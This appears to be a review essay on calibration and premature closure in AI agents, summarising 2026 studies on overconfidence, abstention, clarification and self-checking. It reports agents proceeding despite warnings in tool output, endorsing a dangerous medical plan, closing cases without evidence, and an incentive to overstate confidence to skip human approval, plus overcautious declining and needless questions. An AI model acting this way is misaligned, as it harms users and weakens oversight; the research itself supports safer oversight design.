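*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured how often agents with tools were right when they gave high confidence. Six models answered 41 finance and insurance questions three times each by searching a folder of documents that included a lot of irrelevant material. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but only 81% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence for 81 answers, averaging 94%, and 89% of them were right. When it gave between 80% and 89%, only 65% of its answers were right.

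These error rates are probably somewhat too high, because the marking program rejected some right answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence of 98% would pass the 90% threshold for deleting the disk volume without a check, even though its actual record falls below that threshold. The gap between stated confidence and actual success can be much larger, as with the coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that predicted 73% success and achieved 35%.

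Sánchez also reports that the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, a share that falls to about half under more lenient marking. This is the wrong number for deciding what to check because, like the reviews of doctors' mistakes, it leaves out the confident answers that were right.

Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, can make the model's most confident answers wrong more often. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open-weight models before and after post-training. They asked each version about 22,000 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer and did not ask the model to state a figure. The table shows how often answers with a probability of at least 95%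 were wrong, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of near-certain errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. It rose partly because the trained models were near-certain much more often. The error rate among near-certain answers rose less, by a factor of three to ten, but that is still enough to make it unsafe to take a 95% threshold literally. Chat formatting explains some of the change, though without it the three models they tested still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as before.

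After post-training, errors had moved into the near-certain range, but the models were still wrong less often there than on their less certain answers. By the same counts, they were wrong on 11% to 26% of near-certain answers, compared with 66% to 78% of less certain ones.

### Search results and running code

An agent's confidence also depends on which tools it has used. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after training to use the tools. They compared the average confidence of these three versions on questions that all three got wrong.

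| Questions | Tool | No tool | With tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues think this is because search results are noisy, while a program gives definite feedback. That seems plausible, since a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, but a program can crash or print an impossible number. In the storage case, reading the inventory list is more like a search, and detaching the volume for an hour to see whether anything breaks is more like running code.

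This was a pilot study on one small model, and it covers only wrong answers. If search raised confidence in right answers even more, confidence could have become a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Running code also left the model 87% to 89% confident in its mistakes, so most approval thresholds would still have let many of them through.

### Errors that survive asking again

Asking a model the same question several times often fails to expose a confident error. Huang and colleagues took ten new samples for each near-certain error, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept producing the same false answer. Before post-training, a measure based on agreement between samples had separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but after post-training its AUROC fell to 0.51. Okutomi (2026) similarly found in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*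 that overconfident errors in three open-weight models were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances than confident right answers.

One way to produce such an error is to leave out a fact that the model has no reason to look for. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names in an attached list and, in another clause, obliges a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answers wrongly when it sees only the reporting clause and correctly when it also sees the definition.

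Wu and Xiao tested models on invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 37% of questions wrong when a familiar word had a special meaning, but only 4% when the word had its usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% and 15% wrong. When the researchers sampled ten more answers from DeepSeek for each question, all ten repeated the same wrong answer for 41% of its errors. On the redefined words, DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 and agreement between its samples had an AUROC of 0.56. Both are close to chance (0.5), so neither was much use as a warning.

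Supplying the missing definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking it to write its own definition first raised accuracy only to 71%, because this corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. A definition also made confidence more useful. For Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer, it raised the AUROC on the same kind of question from 0.64 to 0.82. An agent could make the same kind of mistake if a company gives the name "scratch" to volumes that a nightly job depends on, and its confidence would be least informative when it most needed to look something up.

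A second model may not catch these errors either. DeepSeek also gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, while Wu and Xiao would expect 29% if the two models' errors were independent.

The newest models also make persistent errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, and ran each one six times.

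| Model | Chance that one attempt fails | Chance that four attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra fails a prompt once, it will almost always fail the same prompt three more times. For the other two models, the chance is about two in three or a little higher. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, but they looked for expressions of doubt in the wrong answers and found them in 39% of the failed prompts for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not look for doubt in the right answers, so these figures can't show whether doubt is a useful warning.

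Asking the same question several times does help detect errors in some models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. The model's average stated confidence on factual questions was 99%, with an AUROC of 0.47, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems. Declining to answer when the samples disagreed cut the rate of confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%, but it required extra computation and left more questions unanswered. Developers therefore have to test whether their own model repeats the same errors across samples.

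### When confidence cannot choose what to check

A rule that checks low-confidence answers works best when those answers contain the errors that a check would correct. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* by having a small model answer first and then passing half of the questions to a larger one. They used pairs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, and measured confidence as the gap in probability between the two most likely options.

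On a test of knowledge and reasoning, a small model's low confidence predicted which of its errors a larger model would correct barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Passing the larger model the half of the questions with the lowest confidence was significantly better than passing it a random half only for Llama 3.2, and only by 1.1 percentage points. This confidence rule reached 20% to 25% accuracy, while a perfect choice of questions would have reached 33% to 36%, so the larger model could have corrected many more errors. On reading comprehension and topic classification, the AUROC was 0.61 and 0.71 respectively, and the confidence rule beat random choice for all three pairs of models. These models are very small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the agents companies use now.

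The first result doesn't support confidence-triggered checking. Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and is wrong 20% of the time at every level of confidence. A developer who can make only 100 checks will find about 20 errors whether they check the least confident conclusions, the most confident ones or a random sample. Checking only the most or least confident conclusions misses the errors at the other end of the range, while a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Choosing by stakes would be better still, because errors are equally likely everywhere but some do much more harm.

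Checking the most confident conclusions would find more errors than checking at random only if the AUROC were below 0.5. This sometimes happens. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a small case study in which six models guessed the age of a writer. Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The study centres on a passage designed to mislead, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

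Lin and colleagues found a stronger example in a simulated household, where Llama-3.1-8B had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Its stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.29, so high confidence was a sign of failure in this setting. The stated chance rose from around 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, although long runs usually failed. The number of steps taken was a better sign of failure, with an AUROC of 0.77, so a developer should check runs that are taking too long rather than those with high stated confidence.

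### Where confidence works

Results below chance are exceptions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on two broad sets of exam questions and found that higher confidence generally meant higher accuracy, although most of the models were overconfident. On the set with images, even the best calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10 points, and the worst gap was 60 points. As a remedy, the paper proposes that people check a random sample of answers from each confidence group.

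Some models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones very well. On rheumatology questions, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, using the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. That is slightly better than the Leiden doctors, whose ratings scored about 0.8 against autopsy results, though the range of uncertainty is wide. With scores like these, checking the least confident answers first would find errors much faster than checking at random.

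But a good score on one task doesn't carry over to the next. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna judged whether other models' text contained false statements, and its AUROC averaged only 0.67. On one type of false statement, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. In a small test of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering about 2,000 decisions, confidence was a useful guide to which answers needed review in structured question answering but had little value for software engineering. This is a concern for agents because their work is often closer to software engineering than to question answering.

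### Models that are too cautious

Models can also be underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents based on Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude predicted all 104 matches, and the outcome each agent rated most likely happened more often than the agent had forecast. Some of this may be luck, since favourites also did better than the bookmaker's odds implied. If an agent really is underconfident, a rule that requires checks when confidence is low will lead to too many of them, and correcting the confidence figures would save money without letting more errors through.

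A model that is underconfident on average can still make confident errors. In the household tasks, Llama and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, also rated their confidence in each action, and on average those ratings were too low. But at the first action that set them back, both models were about 85% confident on average, and they completed the chore in no more than a tenth of those runs.

### Training confidence to predict the outcome

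Developers can fix poor calibration fairly easily by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't make an uninformative score useful. When Lin and colleagues rescaled Llama's forecasts in the household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.65 to almost zero, but the AUROC rose only to 0.50. The rescaled forecast was close to a constant 11%, the average success rate across all the steps. Like agent A in the first section, it was calibrated but no help in deciding which runs to check.

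Ranking an agent's runs more accurately by their chance of success requires more information than its stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of an agent's whole run, such as how its certainty changes between steps, and fit a simple statistical model to predict success from them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reduced the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. A developer would therefore have a much more accurate estimate of how often the agent fails on that exam, but would be only slightly better at telling which runs failed.

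*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) instead trains the agent itself to state, at every step, its confidence *c* that the whole task will succeed. Once the run ends, the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

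Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs.

| Task | AUROC before training | After training | From step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The improvement is large, but the last column shows that on two of the tasks, a developer could predict success at least as well without asking the agent anything. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned more than its position in the run.

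In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at the household chores. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. It mostly learned which chores it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. An agent trained this way might ask for help with storage outages because it often fails at them, but not detect that it has just chosen the wrong volume.

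Xuan and colleagues also rewarded search agents for right answers and accurate confidence, which reduced ECE by as much as 68% and improved AUROC by up to 17%. In these schemes the agent gains nothing from avoiding review. If a developer also rewarded it for finishing without human approval, it would again have an incentive to overstate its confidence, as Lovén and colleagues described.

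## Whether models stop gathering evidence too soon

An agent has to find an answer and also decide whether it has enough evidence to act on it. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Before Agents Decide* that developers have paid too little attention to the second task. The agent with the disk volume might be right that nothing uses it, but it still shouldn't delete the volume after reading one outdated list. Tests that score only answers can't show whether a model should have gathered more evidence.

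### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

The studies of doctors did not establish whether confidence itself makes someone stop looking. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question on language models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer.

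OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mainly those where it had given its answer a low probability. It was equally likely to answer or decline when this probability, rescaled to match its accuracy, was about 77%. Question difficulty made little difference to whether it declined once the researchers accounted for this probability.

That is only a correlation, so they intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, using a technique called activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the network's internal activity on 25 questions where it had been confident and on 25 where it had not. Adding that difference to the network's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so.

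| Strongest steering | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 50% | 43% |

Without steering, the model declined 28% of the questions. With steering, it declined fewer and gave many more right answers, but also three times as many wrong ones. The questions were the same, so the steering must have caused the difference.

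It is less clear that the steering changed the model's confidence in its answers. The researchers sorted the questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining, so they may have isolated a general willingness to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through confidence, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is almost the same as the behaviour they were trying to explain.

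In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model declined, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. However, it was a worse predictor of whether the answers were right.

The researchers also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but they didn't apply the numbers literally. At a threshold of only 46%, GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma mostly ignored the instruction until the researchers reworded it. A developer who tells an agent to proceed only above 90% confidence can't assume that it will follow that rule.

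### Questions with the right answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models abstain when they lack a good answer. They took 990 multiple-choice medical questions, about half from a US collection and half from an African one, and removed the correct option from half the questions in each set. The instructions let the models abstain if no option was appropriate. On average, the five models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time.

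The researchers then added a safety prompt, which told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. They also tested open-ended questions, with a different safety prompt that told the models to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to admit when they lacked information. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately before and after the safety prompt.

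| Model | US exam questions, right option removed | Open-ended health questions | Queries designed to elicit unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

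The safety prompt slightly reduced most models' accuracy on the exam questions that still had a right answer, with four models losing an average of one percentage point. Grok 3 improved the most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones.

Even with the prompt, the models answered nearly half of the unanswerable exam questions. They may have been highly confident in wrong options, or they may not have followed the instruction. The models had to state their confidence with every answer, which would help to settle this, but Handler and colleagues don't report it. Without those figures, the test shows how often models answer when the right answer is missing, but not how often they are confident and wrong, since a model might choose an option it thinks is only 30% likely.

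The 70% figure also depends on the task. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that some questions might have no right answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o then declined to answer more than half of the questions, even though they all had a right answer.

### Urgent and harmless-looking cases

Handler and colleagues took their 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. On average, the models answered 30% of them inappropriately. The failures were concentrated in cases where information was missing but nothing suggested danger. The models failed 81% of those cases, compared with 19% of cases where information was missing and the situation might be urgent.

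In one harmless-looking case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave almost no context. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Handler and colleagues suggest that models have learned to react to explicit signs of danger but not to missing information.

That seems plausible, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. In harmless-looking cases, a model failed if it answered without asking for more information. In urgent cases, it failed if it gave advice without appropriately escalating, for instance by sending the patient to hospital. A model could pass the urgent cases by recognizing the danger, without noticing that information was missing.

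Caution that depends on visible danger is similar to stakes-triggered checking, and it can also fail if the model misjudges the stakes. For example, an agent might be careful with a volume named "production-database" but careless with one named "old-backup".

The queries designed to elicit unsafe answers are weaker evidence that models stop too soon. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan even with the safety prompt. The query already contained the evidence they needed, so they failed by not challenging a dangerous request rather than by gathering too little information.

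The safety prompt didn't make the models noticeably more cautious on open-ended questions that contained enough information. They asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of those cases with or without it. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, did the main scoring, but its scores matched Claude Opus 4.7's fairly well.

### Investigations that should stay open

Unlike an exam question, the test in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) lets a model look for more evidence. It uses 731 investigations of transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server incidents. The model starts with a brief, a few records and the titles of all the other evidence. It can request up to 12 items at a time, over at most 15 turns. It must then close the case with a conclusion, or leave it open and say what is missing.

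For accidents and defects, the right decision depends on whether the official investigators determined the cause. In one case, a small plane failed to climb on its first two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A later engine test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had overseen the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official report left the reason for the loss of power undetermined. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the reason for the cylinder's condition was unknown, but it closed the case.

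The main results cover 64 accident and defect cases. Gemini named the right cause in 84% of them, but in 91% of its answers it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It closed all 23 cases where the investigators had found the cause, and 17 of the 41 where they had not.

The 91% figure depends heavily on the judge. It comes from GPT-6 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in only 55% of the same answers. Gemini also left 24 of the 41 undetermined cases open, so its decisions about when to stop were better than its wording suggests.

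A model could do well on these decisions without reading the evidence, because some agencies usually find a cause and others usually don't. A rule based only on where a case came from scores 83% when averaged over the two kinds of case, compared with 79% for Gemini. Bi and colleagues therefore also tested whether the decision to close depends on the evidence. They took the 23 cases with a known cause and removed the items that supported the conclusion. In a comparison version, they removed the same number of other items.

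A careful investigator would close the comparison version much more often than the version without the supporting evidence, but Gemini closed the first every time and the second 93% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that a capable model closes cases without enough support, though it comes from only 23 cases. Supporting evidence here means the items that GPT-6 Sol cited, so Gemini may sometimes have found other grounds for the same conclusion.

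### Teaching a model when to close

Bi and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make these decisions. They first fine-tuned it on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, which could see the official outcome for most of them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly closing cases or leaving them open.

| Model | Closed when the cause was known | Left open when it wasn't | Overstated (GPT-6 Sol as judge) | Overstated (Sonnet 5 as judge) | Fall in closures without supporting evidence |
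|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 81% | 19% | 97% | 81% | 6 points |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 45% | 94% | 35% | 11% | 26 points |
| Qwen, after reinforcement learning | 81% | 85% | 38% | 20% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 91% | 55% | 7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 85% | not judged | 5% | 48 points |

Fine-tuning made the model much more careful, but the share of warranted closures fell from 81% to 45%. The model named the right cause in 56% of its answers, barely more than the 54% before fine-tuning. When it left a case open, it named the specific evidence it lacked only 32% of the time, so its caution would often be little help to the person who took over.

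After reinforcement learning, the model again closed cases that warranted closing and still left most of the undetermined cases open. But its decisions depended less on the supporting evidence than before, and the share of its answers discussing the main alternative explanation fell from 38% to 17%. The reward was based only on whether the decision was right, so the model had no direct incentive to decide for the right reasons.

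At these rates, the fine-tuned model would wrongly close about 3 of the 41 undetermined cases and needlessly leave open about 13 of the other 23. After reinforcement learning, it would wrongly close about 6 and needlessly leave open about 4. With this mix of cases, the more cautious fine-tuned version is better only if a wrong closure does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. In the storage example, a wrong deletion does ten times as much harm as abstaining, so the extra caution would be worthwhile.

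The training was also easy to get wrong. When Bi and colleagues left out the examples of open cases, the model never left a case open. When they also rewarded every answer for its quality, as scored by another model, the model being trained closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. Without training, the model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers when told to keep a list of its hypotheses and the evidence for each.

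Bi and colleagues conclude that a generally capable model doesn't necessarily know when to close a case. GPT-6 Sol's results give reason to doubt this, because it matched the trained model's decisions and responded most to missing evidence. But the evidence test favours GPT-6 Sol, because the researchers removed the items it had itself cited.

### Misreading the evidence already found

Gathering more evidence doesn't help an agent that ignores the evidence it already has. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a failed tool or a contradiction between two records, which meant the model should complete one task and hold back on the other. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but only 59% of those where they should have held back. They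 were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

In 74% of the failures where the problem became apparent only while the agent was working, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway, so another check would probably not have helped. Other agents checked too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

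A model may also misjudge how much its evidence covers. When the inventory shows no server using the disk volume, the model can conclude that nothing uses it only if the inventory covers every server. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this with pairs of records that listed the same facts. In each pair, one record was complete, so a missing item was really absent, and the other didn't fully cover the question.

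When the record explicitly stated whether it was complete, three fairly small models got both halves of at least 95% of these pairs right, after the researchers had explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the type of source only implied whether the record was complete, they got at most 15% of pairs right. Their usual mistake was to treat the partial record as complete. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced this error, but it also made them reject complete records more often. A developer could therefore prevent many such mistakes by having the inventory tool state which servers it covers and when it last updated.

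### Asking when enough is known

Agents can also ask too many questions. The scoring guide for *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing details, counts it as a fault when an agent asks about something the task already states. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models guided by instructions alone tended either to ask for clarification on every query or to ask questions too vague to get the information they needed.

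*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested agents on simulated shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half of the requests. At every step, the agent separately rated its confidence in its next action and its doubt about what the user wanted. If the doubt reached 0.5, it had to ask the user. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of the incomplete requests but also about 65% of the complete ones. GPT-5.1 rarely asked needlessly, but it did not ask about roughly half of the incomplete requests.

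The two ratings are useful because an agent can be sure how to carry out a request and still have misunderstood it. It might be 95% sure that deleting the volume will free enough space without knowing whether the owner would accept losing the data. On average, agents that gave both ratings were better at identifying incomplete requests than agents that gave only one. But their average success rate was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method, possibly because the extra self-assessment distracted them slightly.

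Training can make questions more useful. Li and colleagues rewarded their model according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer. This reward is close to the value of a check but ignores how much harm a wrong answer would do. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a small trained model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

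### The same mistake that doctors make?

Models, like doctors, sometimes settle on a conclusion before the evidence supports it, but the cause may be different. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need more information. A model strongly inclined to answer could stop gathering evidence too soon whether its confidence is high or low.

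Bi's training results fit this explanation. The examples made the model much more willing to leave a case open, even though it barely improved at finding causes. The results in medicine were nearly the opposite, since teaching doctors to recognize biases did little and teaching them about similar diseases helped. One possible reason is that a doctor who stops early may not know what else to look for, while Bi's model had a list of all the remaining evidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because studying 545 worked examples is much more intensive than attending a 90-minute seminar.

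Examining a model's internal activity hasn't yet revealed when it stops gathering evidence too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B investigate each of 100 questions ten times, and compared its internal activity across the runs. Where the activity was similar by the fourth step, the model went on to behave more consistently. But the activity was about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Much of the similarity arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence. Norman made a similar objection to the studies of doctors, that anyone who sees the same misleading evidence will tend towards the same conclusion.

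Removing the supporting evidence, as Bi did, tests for premature closure better than recording reading times, as Al Essa and colleagues did. A student who skims may have good reason to be sure, but a model that reaches the same decision with or without the supporting evidence probably isn't relying on it. A developer could run the same test on the storage agent by hiding the access log and checking whether the agent still proposes to delete the volume. Neither Handler nor Bi reports stated confidence, but if the developer also recorded it, the test would show whether the agent is usually confident when it makes these unsupported decisions.

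## Experiments that make models look again

A developer who worries that an agent stops too soon can make it reconsider what it has already seen or gather new evidence. Researchers have tried both on language models. Reconsidering helps on some tasks and hurts on others. New evidence can help much more if it distinguishes right conclusions from wrong ones.

### Reviewing a finished patch

The coding agents mentioned earlier, which predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, were part of a larger experiment in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Jean Kaddour and colleagues, February 2026). Three models attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding changes to real software. For each attempt, another agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

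Some of these estimating agents saw only the task and the existing code, before any work had begun. Others saw the record of the work when it was a quarter, half or three quarters done. The rest reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). Ordinary reviewers judged whether the patch was correct, while bug-finding reviewers were told to look for faults before giving an estimate. All the agents could read and search the files, but none could run the code.

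| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted by ordinary reviewers | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted by bug-finding reviewers | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of ordinary reviewers | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC of bug-finding reviewers | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

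Ordinary reviewers had more information than the agents that predicted success in advance, yet they were slightly worse at telling successes from failures. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but all three models showed the same pattern. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because it doubted that the coding agent could find the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer who saw the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

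### Does looking for bugs find them?

The bug-finding instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. Across the three models, it also cut the share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. However, most of the patches failed, so any reviewer who lowered every estimate would have become better calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that failed.

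| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all estimates about equally, so it didn't help identify which patches to distrust. Rescaling the ordinary reviewers' estimates to match actual success rates produced much better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. A low error is easy to achieve, since a reviewer that gave every patch 35% would have an error of zero. Still, a developer who only wants calibrated estimates can get them without a second look.

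For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, as expected if the reviewers were finding real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the experiment had only 22 successful patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude. Bug-finding may help some models, but it needs a larger test.

Even if looking for bugs does help, the more critical attitude may not be the reason. In one task, an agent had added a missing field to a list, and an ordinary reviewer gave the one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. A bug-finding reviewer also read the code that builds the program's output, which the ordinary reviewer apparently hadn't considered. It saw that this code would leave the field out, and gave the change a 25% chance. Bug-finding reviewers took 23 steps on average, compared with 13 for ordinary reviewers, so they may have done better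 because they read more.

### Doubt that grows during the work

Agents that watched the work in progress became steadily less confident.

| Average predicted success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Falling confidence was a poor signal for when a developer should call in a person, because it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini is a possible exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on, though this too rests on 22 successes.

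Claude's average estimate was 17% when the work was three quarters done and 61% when it reviewed the finished patches. The estimate depended far more on when the developer asked than on whether the code worked. A rule that sent any run below 50% to a person would have stopped most of Claude's runs late in the work, both good and bad.

### A model that marks its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested self-checking more directly. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

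This model's rejections are much more informative than its confirmations. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, while about 82% of the answers it confirmed were right, only slightly above its initial accuracy of 75.5%.

Suppose the storage agent checked itself this well. At a calibrated confidence of 95%, a "yes" from the self-check would lower the chance of error from 5% to only 3.5%, and a "no" would raise it to 46%. If a wrong deletion is a loss of 1,000 and abstaining is a loss of 100, as before, the self-check would be worth 12.5, compared with 31 for searching the configuration files. Even 12.5 is too high, because Gemma was considerably more confident in the wrong answers it confirmed than in those it caught. A self-check mostly catches errors made with lower confidence and is weakest on confident ones.

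The researchers then let the model answer again, and accuracy rose to 79.2%. The model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the gain. Judging by the reported significance test, the model corrected roughly 300 wrong answers and changed roughly 40 right answers to wrong ones. So a second look at the same evidence can recover knowledge the first answer missed, at least for trivia.

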